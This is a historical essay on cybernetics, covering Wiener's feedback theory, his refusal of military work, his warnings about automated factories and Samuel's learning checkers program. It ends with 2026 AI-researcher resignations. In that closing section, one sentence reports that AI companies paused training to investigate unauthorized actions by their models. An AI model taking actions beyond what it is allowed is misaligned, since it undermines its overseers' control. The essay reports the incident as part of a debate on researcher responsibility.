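# Early warnings about learning machines and the responsibility of their makers, from cybernetics to AI risk

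## What was cybernetics, and what did it mean by a learning machine?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1947 and published its founding book a year later. Over the next two decades, engineers, physiologists, logicians, anthropologists and a few psychiatrists joined the field. They shared the view that a gun mount, a reaching hand and an automatic factory can be described by much the same mathematics, because each acts, measures the result and corrects itself.

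From the 1940s to the 1970s, some of these people and some of the computer pioneers who worked beside them warned that machines able to learn, reproduce or improve themselves could escape their makers' understanding. They disagreed about what those makers owed to everyone else. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had already imagined machines ruling over people, but Wiener (1948) wrote in *Cybernetics* that automatic control had made Butler's metaphor a "most immediate and non-metaphorical problem".

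### Feedback

Feedback means using information about the results of an action to correct the next action. A household thermostat works this way. Someone sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room's temperature, and the device opens the fuel valve when the room is too cold and closes it when the room is too warm. The correction depends only on the difference between the two temperatures, so the thermostat doesn't need information about how cold the night is or how badly the windows fit. Engineers call this negative feedback because it counteracts any departure from the set temperature.

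Wiener expressed the benefit of feedback algebraically. Let X be the setting, and let A be the factor by which the machinery multiplies any signal that reaches it. If the output is multiplied by some number λ and subtracted from the setting before the signal enters the machinery, the output is X × A/(1 + λA). When λ is 1 and A is 10, the output is 0.91 of the setting, and doubling A to 20 raises it only to 0.95. The output therefore changes little if a furnace is half clogged or twice as powerful as it should be.

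Delay disrupts this correction. If the radiators take an hour to warm up, the furnace keeps burning long after it has supplied enough heat, the room overshoots, and the next correction overshoots the other way. Wiener's limiting case is a loop that only delays its signal by a fixed time. Such a loop is stable only while λ is below 1. Above that, each swing is bigger than the last, and a stronger correction makes the instability worse.

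### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener came to cybernetics through gunnery. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity" in which he could be of use. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), by the historian of science Peter Galison, opens with that letter and is still the place to start on this episode. Wiener ended up working on anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner had to aim at where the aircraft was going to be.

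Extending the aircraft's present course in a straight line no longer predicts its position once the pilot starts to weave. But the pilot's choices are limited. Too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a frightened man tends to fly as he was trained. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow reasoned from these limits that the track already flown must carry statistical information about the track to come.

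They forecast an aircraft's position from its past positions. If f(t) is the position at time t, the simplest forecast is a weighted sum, a₁f(t − τ₁) + a₂f(t − τ₂) + …, where each τ is a delay reaching back into the recorded track and each a is a weight. Given the statistics of the track, the calculus of variations, a standard branch of mathematics, gives the exact weights that minimize the average squared error. No single set of weights worked for every kind of flight. The better the apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more violently small irregularities made it oscillate, so the right weights depended on how the aircraft tended to fly.

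In practice, the device learned the habits of one pilot during one run. In an interview with Najafi, also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), Galison explained that the device began each run with no data and collected them as it followed the aircraft, and that data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another.

Wiener's anti-aircraft machine never became a weapon. Galison told Najafi that it could predict only a couple of seconds ahead, when the guns needed ten or twenty. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, says that it never worked very well, and Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful. Wiener judged it more favorably. He wrote that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for curved flight, but that the principles were sound and the government used them for smoothing data. These accounts can both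 be true. The officials who watched the demonstration still found it uncanny that a box of circuits seemed to anticipate what a man was about to do, even by a couple of seconds.

The failure left Wiener with an idea about people, because his calculations had required him to treat the pilot and his aircraft as one mechanism and the gunner and his gun as another, including their delays. He and Bigelow then asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, whether any illness makes a patient who reaches for a pencil swing wildly around it, as a mechanism with too much feedback swings around its target. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one. Neurologists called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum.

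In 1943 the three men published a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which classed behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal. According to Pickering, engineers had understood negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century, and cybernetics began by generalising the idea as far as possible, from servomechanisms to animals to human intentions.

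In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition of purpose excluded nothing. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful because it reaches a definite end state, and so would a brick that falls on a passer-by. A roulette wheel would acquire a purpose if someone weighted its rim. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful, but replied that it was passive, while a guided missile is active. Their account is thin as a theory of mind, but it let engineers speak of a machine's purpose without first settling whether the machine had a mind, and Wiener continued to speak this way.

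Norbert Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, partly because the steering engines of ships were among the oldest feedback devices. Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of the field's concepts, including one by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

### When a machine learns

The definition of learning that matters most for the later warnings comes from Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on the points where cybernetics touches religion. Wiener describes a system that turns an incoming message into an outgoing message by some rule. A message can be any sequence of quantities that stand for signals, such as voltages. He then adds a criterion of merit, which measures how well the system performs. The system learns if its rule is "adjusted so as to tend to improve the performance of the system" by that criterion. A thermostat doesn't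 learn in this sense, because it follows the same rule however long it runs.

For the predictor, the incoming message is the aircraft's track, the outgoing message is the forecast, and the criterion is the average squared error. The device learns if a computer gathers statistics from its own observations and resets the weights as it runs, but not if a mathematician works out the weights beforehand and fixes them. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener used this example to argue that learning machines were as old as the field.

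Wiener's definition requires a way to score performance, but not understanding, consciousness or even machinery, so a dog or a schoolchild would satisfy it. He contrasts chess, where a player may be very unsure how to win but always knows whether he has won, with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*. There the mallets are flamingos and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nobody can learn a winning policy. He thought a learning machine could in principle take over any task for which people can supply a clear and objective criterion, and he named war and business among the conflicts that people might formalise in this way. The definition leaves open who chooses the criterion and whether it captures what they care about.

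### The machines that existed

The hardware was modest compared with the later talk of machines outgrowing their makers. Gun directors and target predictors were the most developed. The National Defense Research Committee, which the U.S. government set up in 1940, had a division for control systems, and it also funded Wiener's theoretical work, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021).

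Electronic computers came out of the same war. In 1940 Wiener had sent Bush a memorandum recommending machines that would calculate in binary, switch with electronic tubes, store their own data and run from start to finish without human intervention. Bush gave it low priority, but engineers at Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere were soon building along similar lines, and Wiener was careful not to claim the ideas as his alone. He was struck by the possibility of using computers for more than arithmetic. With photocells or thermometers connected to its input and motors to its output, a computer could serve as the central nervous system of an automatic factory.

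Ashby successfully tested his homeostat in March 1948. It had four linked electrical units, each with a movable vane. When someone pushed a vane out of position, the whole set reacted. According to the British Library (2016), the units then cycled through feedback settings from a random table until they found a combination that brought every vane to rest. TIME's *The Thinking Machine* reported that Ashby considered it the closest thing to a synthetic brain that anyone had designed. He was more measured in a letter to the mathematician Alan Turing, which Archives Hub summarises. He thought that the ACE, the general-purpose computer Turing had designed, could imitate the homeostat. The homeostat is a borderline case by Wiener's definition, because it changed how it worked to meet a criterion, but it tried settings at random without progressing from worse ones towards better ones.

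At the end of the 1940s, W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled robots called tortoises. Each had a photocell, a touch switch and two valve amplifiers in place of nerve cells. The tortoises steered towards moderate light and worked their way round obstacles, and visitors readily saw them as alive. The basic model used feedback but could not learn; Walter later built a separate circuit for learning.

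By 1964, a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM was improving through its own experience. It is the only machine of the period that clearly fits Wiener's definition. Chess programs were far behind. Wiener called them "comparatively poor things" that at best matched a competent amateur, and seldom did even that, but his chess-playing friends expected machines of master class within ten to twenty-five years.

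### The people

Most of the argument comes from seven writers. They did not form a school, and one of them, Samuel, took part mainly to argue that Wiener was wrong.

| Person | Dates | Occupation | Text that matters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | 1894–1964 | Mathematician at MIT | *Cybernetics* (1948); *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) |
| Alan Turing | 1912–1954 | Mathematician, codebreaker and computer designer | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) |
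| John von Neumann | 1903–1957 | Mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (posthumous, 1966) |
| I. J. Good | 1916–2009 | Statistician and wartime codebreaker | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) |
| Arthur Samuel | 1901–1990 | Electrical engineer at IBM | "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers" (1959); a reply to Wiener in *Science* (1960) |
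| Dominique Dubarle | 1907–1987 | Dominican friar and philosopher of science | Review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* (December 1948) |
| Joseph Weizenbaum | 1923–2008 | Computer scientist at MIT | *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) |

Wiener, Dubarle and Weizenbaum were also humanists, in the sense that they judged machines by their effects on human choice and dignity. A humanist in this sense can have a technical profession. Weizenbaum wrote programs for a living, and Wiener's wartime report on prediction was difficult even for engineers.

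### Hiroshima and military money

Earlier engineers had worried about dangerous machinery without asking whether they should have built it at all, but the atomic bomb led this generation to ask that question. Within a few years, abstract physics had become a weapon, developed in secret with government money, and people other than its makers had decided how to use it. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb himself. After the war, American analysts walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and, as Galison told Najafi, began to ask in their official reports what would happen if an American city were bombed the same way.

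Cybernetics had developed under much the same arrangements. The government classified Wiener and Bigelow's report on prediction first as secret and later as restricted. Galison puts wartime spending on radar alone at about two billion dollars. By the end of the war, thousands of engineers and scientists had worked on self-correcting devices, and they understood at once what Wiener was talking about. Military funding continued after 1945. In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented to the press the Perceptron, a Navy-funded machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that sorted images and adjusted its own weights whenever it made a mistake. Hardt and Recht quote the *New York Times* reporting that the Navy expected such a machine one day to walk, talk and reproduce itself.

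Anyone who improved a learning machine in these years had reason to think about who would own the result. Wiener, who by then was refusing military work, had explicitly compared automatic control with the atomic bomb. He wrote that long before Nagasaki he had seen it as another power "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil", and that he and his colleagues could only hand it over to the world as it was, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Some of his friends hoped the new science would lead to a better understanding of society soon enough to outweigh the harm, but in November 1947 he called that hope very slight.

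## What did Wiener think scientists owed for the use of their work?

Wiener's refusal of military work became public in January 1947, when the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter he had written to a scientist at an aircraft company. The man was working on controlled missiles and wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee. The magazine did not name him or his employer, but *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies him as an engineer at Boeing.

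### The 1947 letter

Wiener began *A Scientist Rebels* (1947) by noting that the engineer was free to ask the government for the paper he wanted, since it was government property. But if Wiener sent him anything, that would be Wiener's own act. Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it. Wiener thought that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom untenable by showing that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act".

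Wiener gave two reasons for refusing to send a paper to a missile project. The first was that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up putting unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. The second was that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. If both are true, a scientist who sends such a paper can't say he merely answered a question.

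Wiener admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." Wartime secrecy had kept scientists from talking to colleagues on related projects, and sometimes on the same project. If the military continued this in peacetime, he expected it to lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. Wiener did not explain why secrecy would make scientists irresponsible, but a scientist who is not allowed to know what his work is for cannot judge whether he should do it. Wiener was making that judgment for himself when he withheld his own work.

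The weakest part of the letter is Wiener's claim that the only practical use of missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they gave no protection to civilians at home. His own predictor was meant to protect cities from bombers, and a guided missile aimed at a bomber would do the same. American engineers were already developing such a missile. His general argument does not depend on this claim, because it requires only that the people receiving the information are likely to misuse it.

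Near the end of the letter, Wiener conceded that by refusing he could "only protest *pro forma*", because the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an occasion to raise the moral question. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions.

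In the same month he called off a talk at a symposium on fast calculating machines. Strand writes, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, that he did so because the military was funding the event, and that his withdrawal became a national story. She places the symposium at MIT, but it was probably at Harvard. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) describes a meeting on this subject there from January 7 to 10, which the university sponsored jointly with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Visitors saw a preview of a calculator that Harvard was building for the Navy, and one talk was about firing tables.

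The printed program doesn't list Wiener. Julian Bigelow, his partner on the predictor, registered for the meeting. The Harvard student newspaper's report on the first day, *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, attributes two speakers' absences to illness and doesn't mention Wiener. These records confirm that a military body sponsored the meeting, and they fit Strand's story, but neither records Wiener's withdrawal.

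### Knowledge that nobody could suppress

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written later in 1947, Wiener considered the responsibility of a whole field. The people who had contributed to the new science, he wrote, stood in a moral position "which is, to say the least, not very comfortable" (Wiener, 1948). A website has since reprinted the passage as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. Wiener argued that these contributors could not undo what they had started, because the new techniques "belong to the age". If conscientious people tried to suppress the techniques, the work would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

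This is hard to reconcile with Wiener's refusal to send out a copy of his own paper. Triclot calls Wiener's position very difficult, if not contradictory. Wiener knew that inventions no longer came from isolated inventors, so it was unclear how one inventor could be responsible for how they were used. In Triclot's account, Wiener first thought that he could destroy or withhold his work, but then decided that others would soon reach the same results with less concern for the consequences, and that it was better to publicize the results.

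Wiener had already conceded in the 1947 letter that the engineer could find the paper elsewhere, and he was still refusing after he had written *Cybernetics*. In November 1948 he published a sequel to the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. As Strand quotes it, he complained that the independent scientist was turning into "a morally irresponsible stooge in a science factory". He still saw no reason to give his results to an army officer or a corporate scientist if he expected the results to be misused.

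In practice, Wiener published his general ideas and withheld specific help. The two are consistent, because a book about feedback warns the public as well as teaching engineers, while a technical paper sent privately to a missile project only teaches engineers.

The introduction recommends that scientists make sure a large public understands where the work is heading, and that they keep their own research to fields such as physiology and psychology, "most remote from war and exploitation". Wiener followed the second recommendation himself. According to Triclot, he left computer science, where most of the money came from military or related agencies, and worked on artificial limbs for disabled people. Triclot also sees the alliance of cybernetics with the life sciences as Wiener's way of escaping the militarization of American research. That can be only part of the explanation, because Wiener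 was already working with the physiologist Rosenblueth during the war, before Hiroshima.

### The factory without employees

Wiener was as worried about employers as about generals. He wrote in the introduction that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. A laborer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected automatic control to devalue the human brain in the same way, at least for its simpler and more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive this, as skilled carpenters had survived the first revolution, but the average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

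Wiener compared the new machines to slaves. Using them involved none of the cruelty of slavery, but anyone who competed with slave labor had to accept its conditions. He said he did not know whether it would be good for people to lose their menial and disagreeable work. He objected to letting the market settle the matter by counting the money saved. He wanted a society "based on human values other than buying or selling" and expected that reaching it would take a good deal of planning and struggle.

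Wiener therefore thought it his duty to tell the labor unions. He reached one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, who listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. He concluded that union officials were well trained in disputes over wages and working conditions but completely unprepared for larger questions about the future of labor.

On August 13, 1949, he tried again, this time with the United Automobile Workers. Wiener's letter to UAW President Walter Reuther (1949) explains that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He would have advised it to build a small, cheap, fast computer to run machinery as he had sketched in *Cybernetics*, with sensors on the moving parts to report their actual positions back to it. Engineers could fit the same computer to different jobs by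 "taping" it, now called programming.

Because such a machine would be flexible and easy to mass-produce, Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line. He wrote that under existing management the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, but if a war forced industry to replace mobilized workers, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

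Wiener did not want to be personally responsible for this, so he had turned the company down unconditionally. But he told Reuther that it was "manifestly not enough to take a negative attitude on this", because the method was so obvious that other people would soon urge it on the industrialists.

Wiener therefore offered his help to the union. It could get ahead of the corporations, take part in producing the machines and direct the profits to an organization that worked for labor. Or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. He promised to support either policy and asked for no payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to give his ideas to an industrial group with a liberal and honest labor policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

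Wiener's offer to help with suppression is odd, since he had written two years earlier that suppression was impossible, and he warned in the same letter as the offer that these ideas were "very much in the air". He seems to have thought the choice belonged to the workers who would bear the consequences, even if one option was unlikely to work.

Triclot reports that Wiener and Reuther corresponded for several years and considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change. The council was never set up. Wiener's forecast was too early. In 1969, at the end of the twenty years he had given, American car companies still employed very large numbers of people on their assembly lines. He was much more accurate about the engineering, since automated factories now combine sensors, computers and motors roughly as he described.

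Also in 1949, the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on what "the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Lester Markel, the Sunday editor, was dissatisfied with the draft and asked for another. Wiener rewrote it, but the article was somehow overlooked and never ran. *Norbert Wiener: The Machine Age* (dusan, 2013) reports that Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, found it in the MIT archives in December 2012. It reached the public in 2013, almost 64 years after Wiener wrote it. Wiener had said that the best thing scientists could do was to make a large public understand, and he lost one of his best chances to do so when the article didn't run.

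Wiener held to his view of work for the rest of his life. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview published the year he died, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether future machines would take many more jobs. "They will," he answered. He thought the solution was to stop valuing people by the jobs they did.

### Could one refusal change anything?

James Fenwick responded in the socialist weekly *Labor Action* within three months of the *Atlantic* letter. His article, *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), praised Wiener as honest and courageous, but its second part called the refusal "a brave but utopian gesture". Fenwick argued that research had become collective and that only big business and the government could pay for it. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and one mathematician's withdrawal does little to an enterprise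 of that size.

Wiener had already admitted as much in the letter, but he and Fenwick differed over what a scientist should do about it. Fenwick thought that only socialism would remove the causes of modern war and free scientists from serving those who paid them. Wiener thought that a scientist had to answer for his own contribution, whatever system he lived under.

Fenwick also asked where the refusals would stop. Nobody can know in advance which results will have a military use, so a rule against publishing dangerous results might forbid publishing anything. Wiener's case was easy because he knew who wanted the paper and why. His letter is much less help to someone publishing basic research for unknown readers. Moving into physiology reduces the chance of misuse but doesn't remove it.

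Two of Fenwick's other criticisms are weaker. He asked how anyone could oppose missiles and condone the bombing of whole cities by aircraft, but Wiener refused to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", whether by missile or aircraft. Fenwick was also right that scientists, including Albert Einstein, had urged the atomic bomb on a slow-moving military. This undermines putting all the blame on generals, but it supports Wiener's main argument, because if scientists could start such a project, they had a choice about it.

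A later objection came from Robert Fano, an MIT engineering professor who directed Project MAC, a program to build a computer system for more than a hundred simultaneous users. In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked him whether people should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano said this would be like trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea. He said people could build dams and waterworks to control the flow, but anyone who tried to stop it would be swamped. He also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but nobody would think of banning.

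Wiener, interviewed in the same issue, agreed that there was no going back. Asked whether automation was an irreversible trend, he replied that he was not even talking about a trend: "It's an irreversible piece of knowledge." He compared it to what Adam and Eve learned from the forbidden fruit, and said computers would be available whether or not anyone used them.

People still had to decide whether to use them, however. "It isn't necessary, if we make a new weapon, to use it immediately," Wiener said, and he pointed out that people had restrained advances before. His example was an automatic factory that could produce more than the whole market could consume. An owner who simply raised production would reach that limit, and Wiener concluded that automation no longer fitted a policy of laissez-faire.

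In Fano's comparison, technical development is a river that people can only direct, with dams. Wiener thought that only the knowledge could not be taken back, and that its use could still be restrained. Fano's comparison to a knife also fits mass unemployment poorly, since that could happen even if every employer used the machines as their designers intended. But Wiener did not explain in the interview who would restrain the use of the knowledge, or how they would get competing companies and countries to go along.

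Much of this dispute depends on what a refusal is meant to achieve. If the aim is to prevent a project, refusing works only when the person has something others can't easily get, or when enough other people also refuse. Neither was true of Wiener in 1947. If the aim is to keep one's integrity, it doesn't matter whether the project goes ahead. A person can decline to help kill civilians while knowing that someone else will agree to do it. Fenwick's argument about the scale of research therefore defeats only the case for refusal as prevention.

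Wiener told Reuther that he wanted more than integrity, and he tried to get it through publicity. His *Atlantic* letter attracted attention and, according to Strand, made a big impression in Schenectady, New York, where Kurt Vonnegut worked for General Electric. Vonnegut was soon writing "Report on the Barnhouse Effect", a story about a professor who can destroy weapons with his mind and who runs away from the generals who want to use him. Strand reads the story as expressing a hope that an arms race could be averted if enough scientists refused. There is no sign that Wiener's own refusal delayed the development of any missile.

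### The same choice in 2026

AI researchers faced a similar choice in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

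Coxon told the news site Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected the pressure to race to force companies to cut corners. His case against Anthropic was therefore partly a forecast, whereas Wiener was reacting to two cities that his government had already destroyed.

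On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create the methods behind today's AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He admitted that for a long time he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Bengio used the letter to recruit as well, writing that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and others like it lacked time "and people like you".

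In his letter, Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes Coxon giving another reason, that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers in general continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

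Wiener started from much the same premise in 1948, that if conscientious people abandoned the field, irresponsible people would take it over. He concluded that scientists should inform the public and work on something safer. He came closest to Anthropic's reasoning when he told Reuther that he might have to give his ideas to a decent industrial group, but even then he knew of none he could trust to hold on to them.

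The danger has also changed. In these texts Wiener feared what generals and employers would do with machines that worked. Coxon worries that AI companies will build machines that nobody can control, and good intentions are not enough to prevent that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, although he considered the risk from present models low. According to Nolan, he also said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue what people intend. This weakens the argument that a responsible company should build superintelligence first and, to a lesser extent, the argument for staying to do safety research.

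Refusal may be more likely to prevent something now than it was in 1947. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, argues that AI companies fear their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep staff. Resignations and internal protests can therefore change what companies do. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Wiener did not have support on that scale. The effect so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, but on August 28 OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful one.

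Some researchers have left their employers but kept working on the subject. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thought that competition pushed every leading company, including Anthropic, to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

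## How could a machine surprise the people who built it?

When Wiener asked scientists to take responsibility for how their work was used, he assumed they could roughly predict what it would do. By the end of the 1950s, he doubted that even the maker of a checkers program could do this. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written one that learned to beat him. Samuel saw nothing alarming in that, and he and Wiener argued about it in *Science* in 1960. Their dispute is hard to judge without knowing how the program worked.

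### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel finished his first learning program in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he worked on games because they leave out many of the complications of real life. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

In some games, a machine has nothing to learn. Players of tic-tac-toe can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a computer, or a person with enough time, can follow every line of play to its end and always pick a best move. Wiener, following John von Neumann's theory of games, said that such a game has a complete theory. If both players know the theory, the result is known in advance.

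In principle checkers has a complete theory too, and in 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. In 1959 nobody could come close to working out that theory. Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A machine that examined three of them every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries.

His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and estimated the rest. On its turn it generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It usually went at least three moves deep, continued further if a capture was pending, and always stopped at 20. It then scored each position it had reached by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight:

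score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures one side's advantage over the other in a feature, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many of its men stand in the center. Each w is a number that sets how much that feature counts.

The program worked backward from these scores to choose its next move, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Suppose that one move allows replies leading to scores of +20 or −7, and another allows replies leading to +7 or +3. The program plays the second move, because the lowest score it can lead to is +3. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

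Samuel first had the program learn by rote. It stored positions from past games along with the scores it had worked out for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score also came from looking three moves ahead, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played openings very well and recognized most winning and losing endings early, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

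Samuel then had the program change its own weights, the step on which Wiener's argument depends. It was hard to tell when a weight was wrong, because the program could judge a position only by the score its weights produced. Samuel noticed that poor weights do less harm the further ahead the program looks. A score based on looking ahead is therefore more reliable than a score for the current board, so the program could use the first to correct the second.

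At each turn the program compared the score it had saved from its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too pessimistic, so features that had counted in the machine's favor deserved more weight and features that had counted against it deserved less. If the new score was lower, the opposite was probably true. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record. If the two scores had always matched, scoring the board without looking ahead would have been as good as searching to the end of the game.

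To test the changes, the program played against itself as two players, whom Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end. The program also changed which features Alpha used. Alpha had 16 in use at a time and 22 in reserve, and a feature that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the back of the reserve queue.

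In one test, Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly for the first seven games. During games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs played it and found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It improved erratically, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted as a weakness what it had earlier counted as a strength. An early version had also swung back and forth because it compared scores from different sets of weights. Samuel likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in a feedback loop, the fault Wiener had described in his example of the overheated house.

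Samuel did not let the program alter the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed the sign of this term in its scoring formula, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. The fixed term also guarded against a subtler failure, which he mentioned in a footnote. A program that adjusts its scoring so that earlier and later scores agree could succeed perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learn nothing about checkers.

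### A choice that nobody made

Wiener gave a simpler account of learning in *God and Golem, Inc.* He called the score of a possible move its figure of merit. Between games, his machine reviews the record of past play and works out which weights would have given high figures of merit to the positions that led to wins. He mentioned command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and suggested that their weights might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

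Two moves, invented here because Wiener gave none with these numbers, show what the change can do. Move X scores 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces. Move Y scores 2, 3 and 2.

| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Figure of merit at 9:4:4 | Figure of merit at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 1 | 27 + 4 + 4 = 35 | 30 + 3 + 2 = 35 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 18 + 12 + 8 = 38 | 20 + 9 + 4 = 33 |

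Under the old weights the machine plays Y, but after learning it plays X in the same position. The programmer chose a procedure for revising the weights, and that procedure used the record of games to set them to 10:3:2. Nobody chose those weights or decided that the machine should play X. To predict the switch, the programmer would have had to know how the games would go, including what the machine's opponents would do.

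Wiener also doubted that perfect play is the best policy against an opponent who makes mistakes. He wrote that Admiral Nelson defeated the continental fleets because he knew how inexperienced they were, and that if Nelson had assumed they would use the best possible strategy, the fight would have been long and indecisive. A machine that learns from its games can profit from an opponent's habits in the same way. It "absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent", and a trick that beat it last month may not work today.

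Anyone can redo the sums for three features and two moves, but Samuel's program did far more of them. He usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move, and it took 7.5 thousandths of a second to score one position on 16 features, so it could score up to 4,000 positions before it moved. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but a person who needed five minutes for each position would have to work for two weeks without sleep to check a single move, which is too long to do during a game.

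### Wiener changes his mind

Wiener had thought about learning chess machines for years before this. In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he distinguished between a machine's preferences, which it can change, and its constraints, which it cannot. He warned that if a designer fails to build in the rules of chess as constraints, a learning machine may "change without notice" into one that does a totally different task. But he thought the technique of building such machines was still very imperfect and the time for a learning chess player had not yet come.

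The friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined a machine that would govern whole populations. Wiener replied that the machine itself was not frightening, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He feared that people might use such machines to control everyone else.

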